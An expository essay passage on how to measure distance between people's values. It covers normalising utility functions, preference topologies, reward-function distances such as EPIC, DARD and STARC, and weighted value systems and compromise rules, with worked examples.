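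*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) notes that when there are finitely many outcomes, every expected-utility preference except total indifference corresponds to exactly one list of scores that add up to 0 and whose squares add up to 1. For three policies, these lists form a circle, and each of the six strict rankings occupies an arc of 60°. Anna and Ben began about 5° apart, on either side of the border between two arcs. After ten years they were about 50° apart but inside the same arc. Comparing their rankings detects only whether a border separates them, so it showed them converging even though the angle between them had grown.

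(The angle is a metric on this circle, but the tempting shortcut 1 − r isn't. For people at 0°, 60° and 120°, it gives 0.5 for each neighbouring pair and 1.5 for the outer pair, which breaks the triangle inequality.)

*Utility Engineering* (2025) fits a utility function to each language model's choices and compares models by the cosine similarity between their lists of utilities, which equals correlation if each list has a mean of zero. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, which the paper calls "utility convergence". This finding is about different models of increasing ability, not one model reflecting over time. It also depends heavily on which outcomes are on the list.

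### The indifferent person

Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes has a constant utility function. Its range and variance are both zero, so normalising by either means dividing by zero, and its correlation with any other utility function is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues leave such a function as it is. This is harmless for their purpose, because a theory that is indifferent between all the options can't affect a choice between them.

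The natural place for a person who is indifferent between all the options is the centre of the circle, at the same distance from everyone else and halfway between any two opposites. The Kemeny distance similarly puts a complete tie halfway between any strict ranking and its reverse, and it needs no special rule to do so.

But this makes the loss of all preferences a sudden jump. Suppose Anna slowly stops caring about public policy, so that her scores shrink from (100, 90, 0) to (10, 9, 0), then to (1, 0.9, 0) and on towards zero. Her choices between gambles stay the same, so she stays at one point on the circle until her scores reach zero, when she jumps to the centre. If two people who disagree both lose interest in this way, any normalised distance between them stays the same while their interest fades. Whether their disagreement is really fading depends on whether caring less about everything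 is a fact over and above one's choices. Anyone who thinks it is needs a richer value state than expected utility provides.

### The argument from equal say

The most developed argument for a particular scale concerns a different problem, which is how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is right and the theories share no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should scale the theories to give them "equal say", so that a theory's influence depends only on how likely she thinks it is.

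The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed range scaling for this purpose. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli found it arbitrary to equalise the gap between best and worst rather than the gap between the mean and one of the extremes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that equal say gives a reason to choose one scaling over another, and that range scaling does not provide equal say.

In one example, Sophie is almost certain of a form of utilitarianism whose values range from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives. She gives a credence of 0.000001% to an absolutist theory on which every lie is wrong and wrong acts are all about equally bad. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range scaling makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the whole span of twenty billion lives is on the utilitarian one. If her family has four members, saving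 them is worth 4 in 20 billion, or 0.0000000002, of the utilitarian range. The absolutist stakes, multiplied by her credence, are 0.00000001, which is fifty times as much, so under range scaling she must tell the truth. Variance scaling gives the absolutist theory smaller stakes than range scaling does, because a theory that puts nearly every option at one of two extremes has a large variance for its range.

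One general argument for variance scaling starts from uniform theories, which give every option the same score and so have no influence on the choice. If a theory's influence is its Euclidean distance from the nearest uniform theory, then influence is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. Giving theories equal influence therefore requires scaling them to equal variance.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) shows how much the scaling depends on using Euclidean distance. Each distance measure leads to its own scaling, as u, v and w illustrate.

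| Distance from the nearest uniform list | u | v | w | What equal say then equalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the gaps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | average gap from the median |
| Euclidean | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.91 | variance |
| largest gap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | range |

They admit that Euclidean distance "is not obviously correct for this space". The difficulty is worse for a theory of value change, because the argument becomes circular. It needs a distance to choose the scale, but we wanted the scale to define a distance.

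The other argument, from voting power, does not have this problem. If the person slightly raises her credence in a theory, the chance that this reverses the order of two options in her overall evaluation is proportional to the gap between them according to the theory. The benefit of the reversal, according to the theory, is proportional to the same gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the square of the gap. Adding up the squared gaps over all pairs gives a multiple of the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, the result is instead the average gap between two options. The proof assumes that the person starts out ignorant, in a precise sense, about which options and theories she will face.

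This is a good argument about influence on decisions, but it applies poorly to measuring distance. In the book, MacAskill and colleagues present variance scaling as a way to make decisions when theories aren't comparable, not as an account of how theories really compare. Two people at different stages of reflection are not competing for influence over one decision, so they don't need an equal say. Variance scaling may still be a sensible convention for comparing them, because it uses every score and not just the highest and lowest.

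### Which options count

Because correlation uses every score, splitting one option into several can change which of two utility functions is nearer to a third. Suppose the government again splits the motorway into ten possible routes, and the people with utilities u, v and w each give all ten routes a score of 0. Before the split, v is nearer to u than w is, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.70. After the split, w is nearer, with 0.76 against 0.74, although nobody has changed their mind.

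MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two theories that score four options (18, 16, 6, 0) and (10, 4, 4, 22). Both have a variance of 54. If the last option turns out to be two morally equivalent options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, concludes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that range scaling, which he calls the "dumbest" method, has the best formal properties. Adding a copy of an existing option can change the variance but not the highest or lowest score, and he treats this as a serious mark against variance scaling. He also objects that irrelevant information affects the variance. Suppose an agent will choose between two acts worth 0 and 1. Her two possible plans have a variance of 0.25. If she will first learn whether someone wrote a proposal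 in blue or black ink, each equally likely, she has four plans, one for each way of matching acts to colours. Their average values are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the variance falls to 0.125 while the range stays at 1. The ink would therefore cause variance scaling to stretch a utility function whose stakes lie mainly in this choice, relative to one whose stakes lie elsewhere.

Copies can still change a distance after range scaling, however. If the school programme turns out to be two equally good programmes, the Euclidean distance after range scaling becomes 1.04 from u to v and 1.13 from u to w, which reverses the original order. This happens because the distance counts the schools twice, even though the scale hasn't changed. Of the four measures in the first table, only the largest gap after range scaling is unaffected by copies, and it ignores every disagreement except the largest.

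MacAskill and colleagues answer the problem of copies with a *measure*, which gives each option a size such that all the sizes add up to 1. When an option splits, its size is split too. If each of the ten routes has a tenth of the motorway's size, the correlations return to 0.73 and 0.70. Armstrong agrees, in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, that a measure makes it more reasonable to give up immunity to copies. A measure also lets variance scaling handle many theories that have no best or worst option, such as the view that adding happy people always makes the world better. Range scaling can't handle these theories.

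Someone still has to choose the measure, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the agent's credences, before she has any evidence, about which options she will face. This works for a single agent, but two people may start with different credences, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that comparing people requires one fixed set for everyone.

Utility functions can be scaled over all conceivable options or only over those now available. In the book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer available options, partly because nobody can survey all conceivable ones. The article favors all conceivable options, and proves that scaling over available options can lead an agent to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. For measuring change in values, scaling over available options has the same flaw as a distance based on realistic menus, since new circumstances could move people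 closer together without any reflection.

Even when the list of outcomes is fixed, including a few that everyone dreads can make almost any two people look alike. Suppose we add a nuclear war to Anna's and Ben's three policies, and both score it at −99,900. After range scaling, the gap between them over the schools falls from 0.8 to 0.0008, and their correlation rises from 0.65 to within a millionth of 1. This result is defensible, because either of them would give up their favourite policy for the worst one if that lowered the risk of war by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, so they do agree about most of what is at stake. But the scaling also nearly erases their disagreement about schools, which people can spend ten years arguing over.

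### Infinite sets of outcomes

Many outcomes vary by degree, such as the rate of a carbon tax. A utility function over tax rates is a curve instead of a list of numbers. Mathematicians who study such cases often ask only which sequences of preferences approach which limits, and a topology is enough to answer that.

The standard topology for preferences is *closed convergence*. It treats a preference as the set of all pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2020), a revised version of *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert define it by two conditions. A sequence of preferences P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converges to P if

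- every pair in P is the limit of a sequence of pairs, the first from P₁, the second from P₂, and so on;
- whenever pairs taken from infinitely many of the Pₙ approach a limit, that limit is in P.

For example, suppose a person always prefers the tax rate closest to her ideal, and her ideal moves from 60 to 55, then to 52.5, and so on towards 50. Her preferences converge to those of someone whose ideal is 50. The definition is meant to ensure that people with similar preferences choose similarly. If P ranks x strictly above y, then anyone whose preferences are close enough to P will choose an option close enough to x over one close enough to y. When the set of outcomes is compact (for tax rates, when it includes every rate from a lowest to a highest), the Hausdorff metric produces this topology.

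Someone must first decide which outcomes are close to each other, which is easy for tax rates but hard for ways of life. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) stresses how much this choice affects the result and proposes a topology that doesn't require it.

The usual notion of convergence for utility functions is *uniform convergence on compact sets*. The functions uₙ converge to u in this sense if, on every compact set of outcomes, the largest gap between uₙ and u shrinks to zero. For instance, the functions x + x²/n converge to x. The gap is at most 100/n for x between 0 and 10, although for any fixed n it grows without limit as x grows.

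Ideally, preferences would converge exactly when the utilities that represent them do. Mas-Colell's *On the Continuous Representation of Preorders* (1977) proves a weak form of one direction. Under mild conditions on the set of outcomes, some rule assigns each continuous preference a utility function with values between 0 and 1, so that when preferences converge, their assigned functions do too. The theorem establishes only that such a rule exists. Mas-Colell doubted that there was a "simple constructive ("canonical") method" for finding one, and the assigned functions need not be the expected-utility functions that economists want.

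### Preferences that stay still while utilities move

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show how badly things can go with another rule. In their example the preferences never change at all. Applied to Anna, it works like this. Start with her scores (1, 0.9, 0), divide them by k, and add a constant chosen so that the squares of the three scores add up to 1:

| k | tax | schools | motorway |
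|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.629 | −0.271 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.581 | 0.580 | 0.571 |
| limit | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Every row except the last represents exactly Anna's preferences, with the schools 90% of the way from the motorway to the tax. The limit represents someone who doesn't care which policy the government adopts. A researcher who tracked these functions would wrongly conclude that Anna was losing all her values, and could make any two people appear to converge in the same way. The functions are all normalised to length 1, but this rule doesn't fix the shift. If the scores must also add up to 0, as on the circle, only one list of scores represents Anna's preferences, so the sequence is constant.

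Two kinds of condition restore the link. For the step from utilities to preferences, Kim Border and Uzi Segal proved that if utilities converge to a function whose preference is *locally strict*, the preferences converge as well. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are outcomes arbitrarily close to x and y, respectively, of which the first is strictly better. Total indifference is not locally strict, so the theorem does not apply to Anna's sequence. Every other expected-utility preference over gambles on a finite set of outcomes is locally strict. If someone strictly prefers gamble p to gamble q, we can take any two gambles she finds equally good, mix a small chance of p into one and the same small chance of q into the other, and she will prefer the one mixed with p.

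For convergence of preferences to guarantee convergence of utilities, we need to fix the scale of the utility functions. One way is to use two outcomes whose order everyone accepts. *Recovering Utility* considers gambles over sums of money between a and b, and people who never prefer less money to more. Range scaling with the same endpoints for everyone gives a the value 0 and b the value 1 in every utility function, and utilities then converge whenever preferences do. An alternative is to use certainty equivalents, where the utility of a gamble is the sum of money that the person finds exactly as good. This also fixes the scale and gives the same convergence result.

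*Preference Identification* gives a broader result that treats all utility functions representing the same preference as a single point, instead of looking for a good representative. When preferences are continuous and always favour more over less, these points converge exactly when the preferences do. Each point is a larger class than in expected utility, however, because it includes every function that ranks the outcomes in the same order, whatever the gaps between their utilities.

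All these results for infinite sets require an agreed direction of improvement, such as more money. Chambers and colleagues point out that some settings have none, for example when people choose among lotteries over quite different objects and disagree about which objects are better. The same is often true of moral disagreements. Most people would accept less suffering as an improvement, other things being equal, but a retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would not accept it in every case. With a finite list of outcomes, we can set the scale without an agreed direction by making the scores add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, but the scale then depends on every outcome in the list.

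## Reward functions compared by the behaviour they produce

A utility function gives one number to a whole outcome, but many things that people value, such as peace or friendship, last for years and can end and begin again. A *reward function* scores them step by step. It gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which someone in situation s takes action a and ends up in situation s′. Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. (Computer scientists call the situations "states", but these are states of the world, not value states.)

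The *return* of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *strategy* (computer scientists say "policy") is a rule for choosing actions, and the best strategy has the highest average return. The best strategy also depends on the environment, especially its *dynamics*, the probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another.

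Two reward functions can have the same best strategy even though they assign very different rewards. Rescaling is one cause, as it was for utilities, but it is not the only one for reward functions.

### Potential shaping

Suppose a country is always either at war or at peace, and three people score each year by how it begins and ends.

| Year | Greta | Hugo | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| war to war | 0 | 0 | 0 |
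| war to peace | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| peace to peace | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| peace to war | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Greta and Hugo will always agree about what to do if both use γ = 0.9, even though Greta seems to value peace itself and Hugo seems to care only about making peace and not breaking it. Hugo's scores are Greta's plus 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ, the *potential*, is 10 for peace and 0 for war. For a year that begins and ends at peace, Hugo's score is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. Computer scientists call adding a term like this *potential shaping*, and use it to speed up learning.

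The addition makes no difference to anyone's choices because nearly all of it cancels. It takes away for beginning a year at peace what it added for ending the previous year at peace. The only term left is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation, and no strategy can change that. If the country starts at war, making peace at once and keeping it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to Greta and 10 + 0 + 0 + … = 10 to Hugo. If it starts at peace, every strategy is worth 10 less to Hugo than to Greta, so they still rank the strategies in the same order.

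Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best strategies under any dynamics, and that any other addition changes them for some reward function and some dynamics. Ivan, for example, rewards making peace but leaves out Hugo's penalty for breaking it. If a government can make and break peace at will, Ivan's best strategy is to start a war every other year and collect the reward for ending it.

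### Removing the shaping

A distance between reward functions should therefore place Greta and Hugo together and Ivan elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a pseudometric that does this, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps.

The first step puts each reward function into a canonical form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

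C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E means the average over situations S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward of every step out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward of those steps cancels the change. The term with s′ cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. If war and peace are equally likely in these averages, the canonical forms are:

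| Year | Greta | Hugo | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| war to war | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| war to peace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| peace to peace | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |
| peace to war | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |

The second step computes the Pearson distance between the canonical forms. This distance is √(1 − r)/√2, where r is their correlation. A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The distance between Greta and Hugo is 0, although it would be 0.38 if computed from their original scores. Greta and Ivan have a correlation of 0.10 and a distance of 0.67, almost as far apart as two people with uncorrelated rewards (0.71).

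### Regret

One way to interpret a distance of 0.67 in practice is through *regret*, the return that a person loses, by her own scores, when someone follows a strategy other than her best one. Suppose the country starts at war and the government can make or break peace at will. Greta's best strategy, lasting peace, is worth 10 to her. Ivan's best strategy, which alternates between peace and war, is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.3 to her. Her regret is 4.7, or 47% of the range between her best and worst strategies. If the government follows Greta's best strategy, Ivan's regret is 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81%. Regret is not symmetric, so it cannot serve as a metric, but we can use it to judge one.

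Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most the EPIC distance multiplied by the size of the reward function and a large constant, if the correlation covers every step the two best strategies would take. For Greta and Ivan, the bound on her regret is more than 75 points, although she can't lose more than 10. The theorem is more useful for small distances, because it guarantees that regret falls to zero as the EPIC distance does, if the size of the reward function stays fixed.

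In one experiment by Gleave and colleagues, several programs each learned a reward function for a simulated maze, and new agents then trained on those functions. Two of the learned functions were within 0.07 of the true one, and agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true rewards, even after the experimenters moved a wall. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did poorly. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward function to fool their method. It matched the true one except near a remote spot, where it gave a large false reward, and agents trained on it did badly in the maze. When the experimenters sampled steps from an agent moving at random, the distance was only 0.02, because the agent rarely reached that spot. Mixing in steps from an expert, who knew the way around the wall, raised the distance to 0.40.

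### Impossible steps

EPIC's canonical form averages over pairs of situations drawn independently, including pairs that no action can connect. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that for a household robot this means computing the reward for teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from data gives an arbitrary value for teleporting, since nothing in the data resembles it.

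Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the situations in the average:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a situation that could follow s, and S″ one that could follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and nearly all the steps in the average are realistic. In simulations of several agents navigating and of a robot arm, DARD predicted better than EPIC how well agents would perform after training on a learned reward function. But DARD suits environments whose dynamics will stay much the same, while EPIC allows for any change in them. Wulfe and colleagues accept that two reward functions which differ only on impossible steps could justifiably count as different.

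Moral philosophers face a similar choice when they use thought experiments. People's verdicts about impossible cases may reveal principles that are never tested in ordinary life, or they may be as arbitrary as the robot's reward for teleporting.

### What STARC proves

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that EPIC and DARD both count some differences between reward functions that cannot affect choices in a given environment. If an action's result depends partly on chance, only the action's average reward matters for choosing a strategy. Raising the reward for one result and lowering it for another therefore doesn't affect the choice as long as the average stays the same, and neither does changing the reward for an impossible step. The paper calls such changes *S′-redistribution*. Two reward functions rank all strategies in the same order in a given environment exactly when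 they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling.

To compare two reward functions, a STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison", and strictly a pseudometric) maps each to a canonical form that removes shaping and redistribution, divides the result by its size to remove differences in scale, and measures the distance between the two results. There are many ways to do each step, so STARC is a family of distances.

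The main theorems concern worst-case regret over all pairs of strategies, not just the best ones. Someone who relies on Ivan's scores might replace any strategy with another that he scores at least as high. Ivan gives 1 point both to making lasting peace at once and to a strategy that makes peace with a chance of about 11% in each year of war and always breaks it the year after. Greta gives the first 10 points and the second 1, so she would lose 90% of her range if the second replaced the first.

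Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if this worst-case loss, as a share of the range, is at most U × d for some constant U, and *complete* if it is at least L × d for some positive constant L. They add a condition for people who are indifferent between all strategies. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the two reward functions. Every STARC metric is sound and complete, so a small STARC distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

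They also prove that any two distances with both properties are within constant factors of each other, and call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure distance between reward functions. This is only partly true for convergence, because constant factors leave room for STARC metrics to disagree about smaller changes. All STARC metrics must agree about whether the distance between two people eventually shrinks to zero, but two people who have moved from 0.5 to 0.4 by one metric could have moved apart by another.

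Skalse and colleagues accept Gleave and colleagues' bound on regret for EPIC and extend it from best strategies to all pairs of strategies. They object that it limits regret relative to the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the range of achievable returns is tiny. They prove that EPIC is not sound when we measure regret relative to that range.

Suppose Jade scores 1 for each year that ends at war, the opposite of Greta's view, and both also give 100 points to every year that ends in sunshine. Each year has an even chance of ending in sunshine, whatever the government does. If EPIC's averages weight all situations equally, the EPIC distance between Greta and Jade is 0.01, although the best strategy for one is the worst for the other. A STARC metric removes the sunshine points and puts the two as far apart as possible.

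EPIC is not complete either. Suppose two reward functions give points only for one action in one situation, and that action has two possible results. One function scores the results 1 and 0.1, and the other scores them 0.1 and 1. Whatever the dynamics, both give higher total reward to strategies that take this action early and often, so they rank all strategies in the same order, but their EPIC distance is greater than zero. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD is not complete in some environments, because its last term can still include impossible steps, and they note that nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

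In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC metric. In larger environments, the distances have to be estimated by sampling, which is noisier. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward function and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, when it should have been 0, but the other reward functions were in the expected order.

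### Later measures

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduces SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), a pseudometric designed to tolerate missing data. A grid of 10 × 10 squares has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps. EPIC's averages become unreliable when most of the pairs are missing, and the most accurate STARC metrics require more computation. SRRD adds further averages to the canonical form. When reward functions were inferred from the behaviour of various agents, those from the same agent could be matched more accurately with SRRD than with earlier distances.

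Regret is also still used as a measure on its own. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) evaluates an estimate of someone's feature weights by the largest regret the estimate could cause, divided by the largest range.

All the distances so far compare two reward functions, but people rarely know their own. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which replaces one of the reward functions with a person's ranking of some courses of events. (These are the "trajectories" in its name, not trajectories of value states.) It ranks the same courses by their return under the other reward function and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by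 the total number of pairs. It is therefore the swap distance, rescaled so that 1 means full agreement and −1 means opposite rankings.

In their example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 to a successful drive, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, the rankings would be identical and the coefficient would be 1. The coefficient therefore reflects strength of preference only if the options include the right gambles.

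The coefficient helped people choose and design reward functions in two small studies. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set eight weights in the reward function of a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with these reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The paper also gives a smooth version of the coefficient, which a program can maximise directly to learn a reward function.

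### Which differences do not count

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) explains that which reward functions should count as equivalent depends on what we want to compute from them. A great many reward functions give the same best strategy in one environment, but fewer give the same ranking of all strategies.

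Even differences due to potential shaping may matter when comparing values. The 2025 paper on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two histories only if they begin in the same way. Suppose one country starts at war and makes peace within a year, while another is at peace throughout. Greta gives both histories a score of 10. Hugo gives the first 10 and the second 0, so he thinks it much better to have begun with a war. Nobody can choose how history begins, so this disagreement never affects what they do, but it is surely a disagreement about values.

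It could also affect how they change. Suppose Greta and Hugo are considering a fifty-year period, and both accept an argument that later years matter as much as earlier ones, so that γ becomes 1. Greta still wants as many years of peace as possible. Hugo's penalties for breaking peace now exactly cancel his points for making it, so he cares only about whether the last year ends at peace. Like Carla and Dan, Greta and Hugo were at distance zero until they accepted the same argument.

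STARC distances depend just as much on the environment, so, like distances based on realistic menus, they can shrink when only circumstances have changed. Greta and Jade are opposites as long as nobody can control the weather, but if governments learned to control it, the two women would agree about almost everything at stake. If governments instead lost all influence over both war and weather, every strategy would be equally good and all STARC distances would be zero. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence a serious limitation, because an engineer can use the dynamics of the environment in which an agent will work. However, a person who reflects for forty years has no single environment whose dynamics could be used.

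### Behaviour in other environments

Agents with different values can behave identically in one environment and differently in another. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a program that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the program will do exactly what the user wants. When A is no longer available, it will choose C, the user's worst option. A metric based only on their behaviour while A was available would put the user and the program at distance zero.

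The same difficulty affects attempts to learn people's values by watching them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much behaviour can reveal about a reward function. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, however much of it one observes. One also needs a model of how a person's behaviour follows from her values, and the usual models are too simple. Most assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that this describes people poorly.

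Watching someone in several environments can narrow down which reward functions might explain their behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this furthest by letting the learner choose the dynamics under which an expert acts. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges a learned reward function by the regret it causes in an environment other than the one where the program learned it. We can't move a person between worlds to see whether she would still keep the peace. We can ask her what she would do, but her answer may be little more than a guess if the world is very unlike ours.

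## Weighted principles and value systems

A person's guess about what she would do in an unfamiliar world is more useful if she can name the principles behind it. If Greta would keep the peace because she wants less suffering, we also learn something about how she would treat prisoners or animals. Many models therefore represent a person as a list of weighted principles or values, such as fairness and freedom. Such a list is much shorter than a ranking of outcomes, and it applies to outcomes nobody has thought of yet.

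Weights have no consequences, however, until we know what the values mean to the person. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, give the example of a funeral, where Western mourners show respect by wearing black and some Asian mourners by wearing white. Two people could care equally about respect and still disagree about what to wear. Given a list of values and a list of actions, a *value system* in this paper therefore has two parts:

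- an *interpretation*, which gives each action a score from −1 to 1 for each value, positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it works against it;
- a *preference over the values*, which gives each pair of values a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the person cares about both equally.

(A separate score covers not performing the action, since giving to charity may be good while not giving is merely neutral.)

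We can get a verdict from a value system by multiplying each value's score by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose Kate and Liam both give fairness a weight of 0.6 and freedom a weight of 0.4, but have different ideas of what each value means. For example, Kate thinks fairness means giving everyone similar chances, while Liam thinks it means letting people keep what is theirs.

| Action | Kate's scores (fairness, freedom) | Kate's total | Liam's scores (fairness, freedom) | Liam's total |
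|---|---|---|---|---|
| inheritance tax | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.7, −0.5 | −0.62 |
| free university places | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.5, −0.2 | −0.38 |
| flat income tax | −0.8, 0.1 | −0.44 | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.62 |

They disagree about every action, although the distance between their weights is zero. Conversely, if Kate thought that every action promoted fairness exactly as much as freedom, her verdicts would be the same whatever weights she used.

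Something similar happens in real data. Lera-Leri and colleagues built value systems for 34 countries from the European Values Study, a large survey, using two values (religiosity and permissiveness) and two actions (divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples). Religiosity has a similar weight in Estonia (0.26) and Denmark (0.24), but the weighted total for same-sex parenthood is −0.31 in Estonia and 0.41 in Denmark. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer these value systems only as an illustration, and they are rough, because the weight on religiosity is just the share of citizens who call religion important in their lives, and the scores come from the opinions of religious and non-religious citizens.

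### Distances and compromises

The *p-distance* between two lists of numbers x and y is

d(x, y) = (Σ |xⱼ − yⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p is at least 1. With p = 1, this is the sum of the gaps, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. The larger p is, the more the biggest gaps dominate, and p = ∞ stands for the largest gap alone. Estonia's four scores are (−0.52, −0.07, −0.23, 0.24) and Denmark's are (0.25, 0.53, 0.46, 0.75), so their interpretations are 2.57 apart with p = 1, 1.30 apart with p = 2 and 0.77 apart with p = ∞.

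A single distance between the two countries would also have to include the gap of 0.02 in their weights, and somebody would have to decide how much a gap in weights counts compared with a gap in interpretation. Lera-Leri and colleagues don't need to decide this, because they are looking for a compromise between many value systems and treat the two parts separately. For each part, they choose the list s that minimises

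(Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢⱼ − sⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where xᵢⱼ is entry j in person i's list and wᵢ is that person's influence.

Suppose Mia, Noah and Olga give fairness weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and have equal influence.

| p | Compromise | Gaps for Mia, Noah and Olga | Total gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (the median) | 0.1, 0, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 (the mean) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
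| ∞ | 0.5 (the midpoint of the extremes) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

If a person's gap measures how much she loses from the compromise, p = 1 minimizes the total loss, and p = ∞ minimizes the largest loss to any one person. Following earlier work on collective choice, Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first compromise utilitarian and the second egalitarian, and call p the "ethical principle". These labels fit only if equal gaps are equal losses, but Olga might mind a gap of 0.7 less than Mia minds one of 0.1. Both compromises also leave out a lot of information. With p = 1, Olga could lower her weight from 0.9 to 0.3 without changing the result. With p = ∞, adding a million people who agreed with Mia would not change it either, but Olga could raise the compromise to 0.55 by claiming a weight of 1.

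Treating the weights and scores separately can also produce a compromise that contradicts a judgment everyone shares. Suppose Paula gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and freedom 0.1, and scores a new law as slightly good for fairness (0.2) and terrible for freedom (−1). Her total is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so she supports the law. Quentin's weights and scores are the same as Paula's but with fairness and freedom swapped, so he supports it too. For every p above 1, the compromise between two people is the midpoint, which gives each value a weight of 0.5 and a score of −0.4. The compromise's total is therefore −0.4, so it rejects a law that both people support.

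Europe's compromise between religiosity and permissiveness depends on p. When each country's influence was proportional to its population, the compromise weight on religiosity was 0.444 with p = 1, 0.495 with p = 2, 0.521 with p = 3 and 0.580 with p = ∞. Europe as a whole therefore prefers permissiveness if p is 1 or 2 and religiosity if p is 3 or more. The weight for p = ∞ is the midpoint between Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

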